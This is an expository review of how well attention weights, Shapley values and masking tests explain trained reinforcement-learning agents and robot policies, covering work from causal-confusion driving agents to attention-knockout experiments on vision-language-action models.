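# Explaining trained agents with attention weights and Shapley values: what the attributions do and do not reveal

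## What does it mean to explain an agent's policy by attribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes its environment, which is whatever it interacts with, and acts. It also receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and switch traffic lights. Most of these agents now use a neural network to turn observations into actions, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters why the agent chose an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents. Much of this work relies on attribution, which scores the agent's inputs by how much each contributed to an output.

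### A car that learns to brake

*Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) describes a simple agent that drives a car along a straight road towards a pedestrian who is going to cross. Each run is called an episode. An episode ends if the car passes before the pedestrian sets off, the pedestrian reaches the other side, or the car stops completely. It also ends, and counts as an accident, if the car is inside a "safe box" around the crossing point while the pedestrian is crossing.

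The state is the situation at a given moment, and its components, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, are features. If the agent observes only part of the state, for example because a van hides the pedestrian, the features are the components of what it does observe. An action is what the agent does next. We consider only two actions here, brake and coast, although the braking system's action is a continuous quantity. The policy, written π, maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. For example, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to braking when the pedestrian is 20 metres away.

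The agent does not learn to maximise the next reward. It learns to maximise the return, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write as a discounted sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an accident gives a reward of −100 and γ is 0.99. An accident thirty steps away then lowers the return by about 74 points, so braking now to avoid it can be worth a small immediate loss. The value function gives the expected return from each state, v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], if the agent keeps following the same policy.

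### Scores for features

An attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. For the car's decision to brake, it might assign 0.5 to the pedestrian's distance, 0.3 to the car's speed and nothing to the colour of the sky. Some scores come from inside the network, such as attention weights, which are the shares a network uses when it averages over parts of its input. Others, such as Shapley values, come from experiments on the network's inputs and outputs. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which features could become known. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

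A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the policy's general behaviour. The two can rank the same features differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives a driving example in which the sight of a person in the road may matter enormously in a few states, while road markings matter somewhat in many. An engineer investigating one near miss needs the local scores, but a road authority deciding what to repaint needs the global ones.

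Attributions are normally post-hoc explanations, produced after training without changing the policy. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable policy, which a person can read and follow directly, such as a small decision tree that brakes whenever the pedestrian is near and the car is fast. Beechey and colleagues note that such policies often represent a narrower range of behaviour than a neural network can. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its proponents must verify. They cite attention as a mechanism that was considered inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on this.

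### How an agent differs from a classifier

Many attribution methods began as tools for classifiers, networks that map an input such as a photograph to a label. They transfer easily to policies because a policy also turns a list of features into an output. But a policy's inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph. If a car brakes, for example, its inputs at the next step will include a lower speed and a different distance.

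*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) illustrates the consequence with a small grid world. The agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and some squares are ice, which carries a small chance of a large penalty. Asked why the agent moved right, a person might answer that it had picked up the blue key earlier, or that the blue lock lies in that direction. Another good answer is that the agent puts speed above safety and so accepts the risk of the ice. All three answers explain the move without scoring a feature of the current square.

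The objection only partly applies to a policy without memory, which computes its action only from the current observation. The earlier pick-up can affect the action only if the observation still shows it, for example through a feature that records which key the agent holds. Scores over the current features could then cover every input to the computation. They would still not explain why training produced a policy that responds to the key in this way, because that depends on rewards many steps later.

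The scores also do not show where the action leads. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) makes this criticism of feature attribution for a traffic-signal agent and proposes a tree of possible futures instead. The method samples repeatedly from the policy at the current state, simulates the state that follows each distinct action, and repeats this to a fixed depth. An operator can then compare the queues that two signal choices would probably produce. The method needs a simulator, which attribution often does not, and it does not identify which features drove the choice at each branch.

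The output that a score explains can itself be ambiguous. Many game-playing agents estimate the return that would follow each action. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out that this estimate mixes the value of the situation with the value of the action. For example, an empty road might raise the estimates for braking and coasting by the same amount. The road would then get a high score for its influence on the estimate without affecting the choice. Huber and colleagues therefore measure the two separately.

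### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the policy's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers had often conflated the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will act on it.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a hypothetical car in which the two come apart. A network learns to drive by copying a human, from images that show both the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well and fails on the road. Now suppose that someone explains one of its braking decisions with a heat-map centred on a pedestrian. The map would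 be plausible and unfaithful. A heat-map centred on the dashboard light would be faithful, and many viewers would probably conclude that the explanation method was broken.

This car learns from demonstrations and not from reward, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in working systems by printing the previous action on the screen of several Atari games and training networks to copy an expert. In Pong, the networks that saw the extra symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played. Saliency maps can sometimes expose this kind of shortcut. Gajcin and Dusparic recount an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues modified Atari frames with pixels that hinted at the expert's likely move. The resulting agent performed well, and the maps showed that it relied on the hint.

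Human approval of an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Huber and colleagues raise the same concern about user studies of saliency maps for agents.

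One alternative is to test whether an explanation helps predict the policy. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives a language model a written explanation of an agent in the open-world game Crafter, then counts how often the model correctly predicts the agent's decisions in unseen states. The benchmark includes policies with distinct habits, so general knowledge of the game should not be enough to predict them. Under any measure, we should not expect perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is simpler than the computation it describes and leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

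### Masking and insertion tests

An experimenter can test attribution scores by changing the input. Removing a high-scoring feature should change the output, and keeping only the high-scoring features should preserve it. A masking test, also called a deletion test, checks the first prediction by removing features in order of score. An insertion test checks the second by starting from a blank input and restoring the highest-scoring features first.

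"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) formulates both tests for a reinforcement-learning policy using a mask m, which is 1 where a pixel is kept and 0 where it is removed, and a reference image r, which supplies the replacement pixels. The policy receives m·s + (1 − m)·r instead of the true state s, and the tester records the policy's output as the mask changes.

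Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They covered the whole screen and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with the pixels the attribution map scored highest. After each step, they recorded the agent's output for the action it had chosen on the intact screen. A good map makes the curve of these outputs rise early, so the area under the curve measures the map's quality. They left out the deletion test because the maps were made by covering parts of the screen, and the test would have evaluated them with nearly the same operation.

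Huber and colleagues also ran a cruder check, in which they randomised the network's layers one after another and redrew the attribution map each time. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. Randomising the output layer changed the maps from one method designed for game-playing agents less than it changed those from a closely related method, so they looked for the fault.

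The weak point of masking is that it can produce inputs unlike any the agent saw in training. An Atari agent has never seen a screen with a patch blacked out, so it may be reacting more to the unfamiliar image than to the missing information. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, observe that the network's function may not be well defined on such images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way. Few trained agents would meet the training condition.

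*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a remedy for classifiers called ROAR, which retrains the model on the reduced inputs. This separates the importance of the missing content from the effect of giving the model unfamiliar inputs. Retraining suits agents less well because, as Beechey and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, a policy retrained on fewer features solves a different problem and may not resemble what the original agent would do without them. Huber and colleagues settle for filling in the missing content in two ways, with black pixels and with random pixels. Atrey and colleagues change the game's internal state, for example by moving the bricks, so that the game renders a valid screen.

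With an agent, the tester must also decide how long the input stays missing. A car that loses sight of the pedestrian for one step may brake slightly late and recover, but a car that never sees the pedestrian may reach the crossing at full speed. Beechey and colleagues (2023) use separate calculations for an agent that lacks a feature in one state and acts on full information everywhere else, and for an agent that lacks it in every state. The size of an effect at one step does not determine its size over an episode, because small errors can accumulate and the policy may correct a large one at the next step. An agent that lacks an input throughout will also reach states it would otherwise never visit, so the drop in return includes what it loses by handling those states badly.

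### From reading an input to pursuing a goal

People use attributions to support claims of very different strength. For the braking car, they might run as follows.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The policy read this input | The pedestrian's pixels entered the computation | Inspection of the network |
| The action depends on it | With no pedestrian there, the car would have been less likely to brake | A change to the input at that step, and a comparison of action probabilities |
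| The return depends on it | A car that could not see pedestrians would collect less reward | Whole episodes with and without the input |
| The agent pursues this strategy or goal | The car gives way to pedestrians | Predictions about new situations, and tests of them |

A network can read an input without that input affecting the action. An action can also depend on an input that makes no difference to the return. For example, Beechey and colleagues (2025) describe a car that follows a road sign at a junction where both routes to the destination are equally short. A claim about strategy goes further than the other claims because it covers situations that nobody has observed. The dashboard-light car appears to give way to pedestrians in every recording, but the recordings don't establish that it would do so in a new situation.

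*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a parallel argument about language models. It uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which runs from association (does A go with B?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (would B have differed in this particular case if A had been different?). Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. For example, being able to predict from a model's internal activity that it will refuse a request does not alone show that the activity causes the refusal.

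Researchers have often inferred an agent's strategy directly from attributions. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "focusing" and included a hypothesis about what it had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 rested on attention maps, and none of those nine was among the three with such evidence.

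## What do attention weights measure inside an agent?

An attention map shows only part of the computation behind an agent's action. The network multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and the map leaves out the value vectors. The weights are easy to obtain because the network already computes them when it chooses an action. They are also part of the computation, which helps explain why people read them as an account of it.

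### Queries, keys and values

In *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway. The agent observes its own car and six others, one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane. Five numbers describe each vehicle: whether it is present, and its position and speed along and across the road. A small network turns these five numbers into a longer vector, the vehicle's embedding. An attention layer then combines the seven embeddings into one output.

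1. The layer multiplies the embedding of the agent's own car by a learned matrix to produce a query, q.
2. It multiplies every vehicle's embedding by two other learned matrices to produce a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. (This "value" is a vector inside the network and has nothing to do with the value function.)
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides the result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
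4. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, αᵢ. They are all positive and add up to 1.
5. It averages the values using these weights.

In symbols:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

With two vehicles, for example, scaled scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

In a transformer, the type of network that relies most on attention, each element usually has its own query. This is called self-attention, and it turns N elements into an N × N table of weights and N outputs. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) gives the whole calculation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values.

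A layer often runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then combines their outputs. Wan and colleagues found that the weights in one head of their agent reflected the positions of the neighbouring vehicles, while another head put its weight on the car in front, so an average of the two sets of weights would describe neither head.

Transformers also stack layers, so the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. A residual connection adds the input of the attention step to its output, and a small network then processes each element separately. When the elements are moments in time, a mask usually stops each moment from attending to later ones.

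### Why the largest weight may not make the largest contribution

Wan and colleagues assume that high attention weights mark features that are "decisive in generating the policy", although they acknowledge that other researchers disagree. This assumption is incomplete, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose the agent sees only two other vehicles and the attention output feeds straight into the score for braking. The car ahead has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would add 0.1 to the score at full weight. A car cutting in from the left has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 5. The car ahead contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the car cutting in contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An attention map would show the car ahead nine times as brightly, although the car cutting in supplies about 85% of the braking score.

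The effect of removing a car depends on whether the weights change. If we set its value to zero and keep the weights fixed, the score falls by exactly the car's contribution above. If we remove the car from the observation, the softmax gives its weight to the other car. Removing the car that is cutting in would then lower the score from 0.59 to 0.1, while removing the car ahead would raise it to 5, because the car cutting in would have a weight of 1. The car ahead can therefore have a large effect by diluting the other car's value, but we couldn't tell this from the weights.

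Now suppose both cars have a value of 2. The output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and it is still 2 if the weights are swapped or equal. Two very different attention maps could therefore produce the same braking score.

An attention weight measures how strongly the output responds to an input's value. If the weights stay fixed, raising the value by one unit raises the output by αᵢ. A real change to the observation will usually change the keys too, which changes the weights.

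In practice, large attention weights sometimes go with small value vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites a 2020 finding from language models that attention weights on frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) correlate negatively with the size of their value vectors.

### A soft bottleneck over the image

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early attempt to make an agent interpretable through attention. It presents an Atari-playing agent whose policy receives information from the screen only through attention. A convolutional network and a recurrent layer, which has a memory, first reduce the screen to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, issues four queries based on its own state at the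 previous step. For each query, it receives a weighted average over the 540 cells instead of the grid itself. This is a soft bottleneck, because every cell gets some weight, however small.

Mott and colleagues also attached a fixed code for location to every key and value, so a cell's score is the sum of a content part ("what") and a location part ("where"). A query can match ghosts anywhere on the screen, or match whatever is in one area. In the racing game Enduro, one head relied mostly on content, and its weights followed the player's car and the score display. Another relied mostly on location and covered the road just ahead. This split explains why a cell received its weight, but not what the policy did with the cell's value.

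Mott and colleagues concluded that the maps show the information the agent uses to select its actions, though "not necessarily" all of it. They also drew conclusions about planning that go well beyond what the weights show. They ran several tests, which was unusual for work of this period.

- They pasted a fish into the image of the game Seaquest at an unexpected time and place. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The fish existed only in the pixels and so survived, and the agent turned back and fired again.
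- They blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy changed. The sensitive areas corresponded well to the attention map.
- They set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent kept 88% of its score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points.

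The fish example shows that the agent responds to a new enemy and that the weights change at the same time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The cut-off isolates that effect by changing the weights directly. It supports the claim that the agent could mostly do without the lowest-weighted cells, but it doesn't test the ranking of the higher-weighted ones. The car cutting in from the left, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9, would have stayed above the cut-off.

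It is also somewhat unclear what a bright cell represents. Given the sizes of the convolutional filters, each cell draws on a 20-by-20-pixel square. The recurrent layer then combines neighbouring cells at every step, so information about a ghost can spread to the cells around it. The network that chooses the actions also has a memory, so it may be reacting to an enemy that received attention several steps ago.

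### A hard bottleneck

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went further and discarded most of the image. They used evolutionary search to train agents for a car-racing game and a game in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent cuts the screen into 529 overlapping patches and computes a 529 × 529 table of attention weights. It sums each column to get the total weight a patch receives from all patches, and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. A small recurrent controller receives the positions of those ten patches (twenty numbers) and nothing else from the screen. The agent computes no value vectors, so the weights serve only to select patches.

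Selecting only ten patches supports a stronger claim than soft attention can. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so with a soft bottleneck, researchers have to measure whether the low-weight regions matter. In Tang and colleagues' agent, if an edit to the screen leaves the same ten patches selected in the same order, the controller receives the same twenty numbers. If its memory is also the same, it chooses the same action. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

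The claim is narrow, however, because discarded patches still contribute to the totals that determine the selection. An object outside the ten selected patches can therefore change the action by changing which patches are selected. The controller also receives only the positions of the selected patches, not their contents, so a red kerb in one of them can influence the action only by helping to get that patch selected.

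Tang and colleagues changed the scenery without retraining the agent to test whether it ignored irrelevant details. The racing agent normally scored 914. It scored 866 with altered colours, 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen and 898 with a red blob in view. A conventional agent's score fell from 865 to 505 with altered colours and 615 with the bars, but barely changed with the blob. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, however, Tang and colleagues' agent crossed over and drove on it.

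Tang and colleagues also tested the agent with a background of random noise. The original agent selected only noise patches and scored −58. Agents trained in the noise from the start also selected noise patches and never the road, yet they averaged 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy. Presumably the positions of the noise patches tell the controller where the road is not. The attention map correctly shows which patches reached the controller, but a viewer who assumed that the agent steers towards the highlighted patches would be wrong, because it steers away from them.

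*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) keeps the hard selection but replaces the square patches with proto-objects, which are image regions with shared visual properties. The agent then has fewer regions to choose from, and each is more meaningful than a square patch.

### Attention over the agent's history

An agent can also attend over time, assigning weights to earlier moments of the episode. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded episodes, written as sequences of states, actions and returns still to come. The user specifies a desired return, and the model predicts actions that should achieve it.

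One of their tasks was Key-to-Door, in which the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room, and then a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. For this analysis, Chen and colleagues modified the model to predict returns as well as actions, and they plotted its attention weights over one successful episode. The weights were high around the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had formed associations between states and rewards, which allowed it to predict returns accurately.

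They did not test this by changing the weights or by removing the key from the history. The plot is also weak evidence about actions. To predict the return, a model needs to remember the key, but walking to the door is the best move in the last room whether or not the agent has the key. The memory could therefore be irrelevant to the policy.

In *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022) studied a task in which the action depends on memory. Their agent moves through a grid world and sees only the 2 × 3 block of cells in front of it. A coloured beacon indicates which of two flags is the goal, and the agent has to remember the colour until it finds the flags. Its network uses up to 50 recent observations to estimate the return that would follow each action.

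In one plotted episode, the agent gave a high weight to the observation that contained the green beacon at every later observation. In another, the agent could see only the green flag but needed the blue one. It gave high weights to its view of the blue beacon and to its first observation, which had shown both flags, and then backed towards the blue flag. Esslinger and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned which observations matter, but noted that the use of attention weights as explanations was still under study.

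The conclusion is plausible, and Esslinger and colleagues' performance results give it some indirect support. A network without memory never succeeded more than half the time on any of their tasks, while theirs reached about 75% on a 7 × 7 version of this one. This shows that the history matters, but not that the agent gets the colour from the observation with the highest weight. They report no direct test of that, such as changing the beacon's colour in that one stored observation and checking whether the agent heads for the other flag. Their plots also omit weights below 0.2. If one observation had a weight of 0.3 and seven others had 0.1 each, the plot would show a single bar and hide 70% of the attention.

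### From action tokens to image patches

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models use a transformer that represents each image patch as one or more tokens and produces the movement at the positions of the action tokens. Researchers often plot the attention weights from the action tokens to the image tokens as a heat map over the camera image.

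A typical example is *WorldGuide*, in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use recordings of failed attempts to train a policy that avoids similar failures. They show heat maps that are brightest on the object the robot is handling in scene after scene, and they conclude that attention "dynamically grounds decision-making on task-relevant contact regions" rather than on the background. They test the training method by removing its stages one at a time, but they report no comparable intervention for the heat maps, such as covering the object or blocking attention to it.

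The maps colour only the top 3% to 10% of the "attention mass". If that phrase is literal, at least 90% of the attention falls on uncoloured patches. Even a faithful map would not show whether the movement suits the object. In real-world trials with tight tolerances, the policy Liu and colleagues trained succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for two established policies.

### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

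In a network with many layers, a weight on an "image patch" may not concern that patch. Each position starts with information about its own patch, and each attention layer then mixes in information from other positions. By the last layer, the position that began as a corner of the table may carry a good deal of information about the cup, but a heat map from that layer would still show its weight over the table.

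Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original inputs. The method first averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. It then allows for the residual connection, which carries each position's own content forward, by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Finally, it multiplies these tables together from the last layer down to the first. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that this multiplies the weights along every path from an input to an output and adds up the results.

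Suppose there are only two patches, a cup and a table. In the first layer, the table position attends to the cup with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with 0.2, while the cup position attends only to itself. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the table position counts as 40% cup and 60% table. The action then attends to the table position with a weight of 0.9 and to the cup position with 0.1. (We ignore the action's own residual connection.) The table's weight is 0.9 in the raw map but 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under rollout, which gives the cup the remaining 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

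Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared the words' ranking by this measure with their ranking by attention. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 with raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. For a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared attention with the output's sensitivity to small changes in each input, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

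Rollout corrects for mixing but ignores the value vectors, so it would still rank the car ahead above the car cutting in from the left. It also ignores the small networks between the attention steps. In agents that use attention over their history, the mask lets early moments influence more positions than late ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will therefore favour the start of the sequence unless the user first corrects for how many positions each moment can draw on.

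## Do attention weights show what an action depends on?

Attention weights are a rough guide to what an output depends on, and they can miss the most important input. Language-processing researchers argued about this in 2019, but the most informative tests on agents are much more recent and mostly involve robot policies.

### "Attention is not explanation"

In the late 2010s, many papers highlighted text by attention weight and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. Their networks classified documents, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the main version, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

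Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. To check for agreement, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. The other was based on how far the prediction moved when they left out each word in turn.

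They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention agreed only modestly with the gradients (0.37) and the leave-one-out scores (about 0.3). For posts about hockey or baseball, both figures were about 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

The encoder seems to cause much of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65. A recurrent encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer, much as the layers of a transformer do, so the weight on one word may actually reflect its neighbours.

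Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights at random, which often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. The main exception was a task that used hospital records to identify patients with diabetes. For patients who had it, shifting the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

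Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ignoring the encoder and checking only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that the attention layer averages. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But it changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of documents, even though these networks typically averaged over ten or fewer sentences.

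Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. Going in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than going in random order, but going by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer still. For 10 of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the test documents. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

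### The reply, and what an explanation has to deliver

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the substitute weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text and inserted into a network that might never have computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1.

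- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On one news dataset the score barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), so attention was doing little there and the dataset could not settle the question. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably from run to run, which makes it less remarkable that a search can find different ones.
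- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned for itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. This worked, but for a given change in prediction the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. The simpler network scored only 0.503 on the diabetes task when it used weights from such a network.

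The third test shows that the weights contain information about which words predict the diagnosis, but it does not show that the original network's prediction depended on those words. The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace, because it produced networks with nearly the same predictions but quite different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

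Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. If it only has to be plausible, a second rationale does no harm, and the explanation should be evaluated by asking people. If it has to be faithful, we also need to know what it claims. An attention map accurately shows the proportions in which the network averaged its vectors, but this doesn't establish that the braking car would have acted differently without the pedestrian. The closest evidence on that claim in this dispute is the leave-one-out comparison, in which attention did rather poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the paper convincing.

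Later work suggests that how well attention weights explain an output depends on the network's design. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information each vector carried about the output. The weights were most reliable in networks that combined a recurrent encoder with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network. They were less reliable with the scaled dot product, which transformers use. When weights were nearly equal, their order meant little. Even the good results don't establish what the output depends on, because a vector can carry information about an output without the network using it.

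### Attention maps and knockout in robot policies

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared attention maps with interventions on the same robot policies. It mainly studied two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5. Both controlled a simulated robot arm in LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of tasks. One suite, LIBERO-10, consists of long tasks, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it.

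Shi and colleagues mapped the attention from the action tokens to the image patches. They used the simulator to find which patches showed the robot or a relevant object. The maps looked sensible, and during the stove task the attention moved from the stove to the pot.

For the interventions, they used attention knockout, which adds a very large negative number to chosen attention scores before the softmax. The corresponding weights become zero, and the remaining ones increase so that they still sum to one. They blocked the action tokens from attending either to the text or to the image, in every layer, and counted how often the robot completed its task.

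| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest image patch is on the robot or object (LIBERO-10) | 96% | 63% |
| Share of image attention on the robot or object (LIBERO-10) | 59% | 63% |
| Success on LIBERO-10 / Goal / Spatial / Object, nothing blocked | 58% / 74.5% / 75.5% / 74% | 93.5% / 96% / 98.5% / 99.5% |
| Success with text blocked during action generation | 0% / 0% / 0% / 0% | 39% / 96.5% / 99% / 98% |
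| Success with image blocked during action generation | 1% / 16% / 44% / 32.5% | 0% / 4% / 0% / 0% |

Blocking the text cut OpenVLA's success to zero on all four suites, while blocking the image left it with some successes on each. Someone who saw only its attention maps would probably conclude that it chose its movements by looking at the right things, because the brightest patch was on the robot or a relevant object about 96% of the time. The share of image attention on the robot or object was nearly the same for the two policies, although they responded very differently when the text or image was blocked.

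The map could not have shown this because it covers only the image. Suppose an action token gives 95% of its attention to the text, 3% to the robot or object in the image, and 2% to the rest of the image. A map scaled to the image patches shows 60% on the robot or object. A token that ignored the text and gave 60% of its attention to the robot or object and 40% to the rest of the image would produce the same map.

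Rescaling can also hide which camera view receives more attention, as in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), which scales each view's map to the same total. The paper then subtracts the policy's average map over 100 reference frames and keeps only the positive values, so a region that receives the same high attention in every frame would disappear.

Blocking the text in OpenVLA also seems to block much of what the policy has extracted from the image, so we should not conclude from the knockout that the policy relies on the words of the instruction. The prompt follows the image patches, so its positions can take up information from the image before the policy generates an action. With the image blocked during action generation, OpenVLA still succeeded 44% of the time on the Spatial suite. When Shi and colleagues also blocked access to the image while the network was processing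 the prompt, success fell to zero.

Blocking all the text reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 from 93.5% to 39%, but most of this loss seems to come from two tokens that contain no information about the task. Blocking only those tokens, a start marker and a line break, reduced success to 57.5%, while blocking only the instruction words reduced it to 86%. The full drop therefore seems to overstate how much the model uses the instruction.

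### What happens when the instruction changes

An experimenter can also change the instruction without changing the network. Shi and colleagues changed object names in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" reduced the success rate from 75% to 30%, and replacing "book" with "mug" reduced it from 90% to 30%. Replacing "butter" with "milk" reduced it only from 100% to 90%, and the success rate rose after two other edits. They concluded that the text has a limited influence and that the policy often stays with the original task. But success rates do not show which object the robot reached for when it failed.

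Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did record this. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 (another vision-language-action model), and two policies that also learn to predict future images. They kept the scene the same and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the newly requested object in 0.5% to 13% of trials and for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

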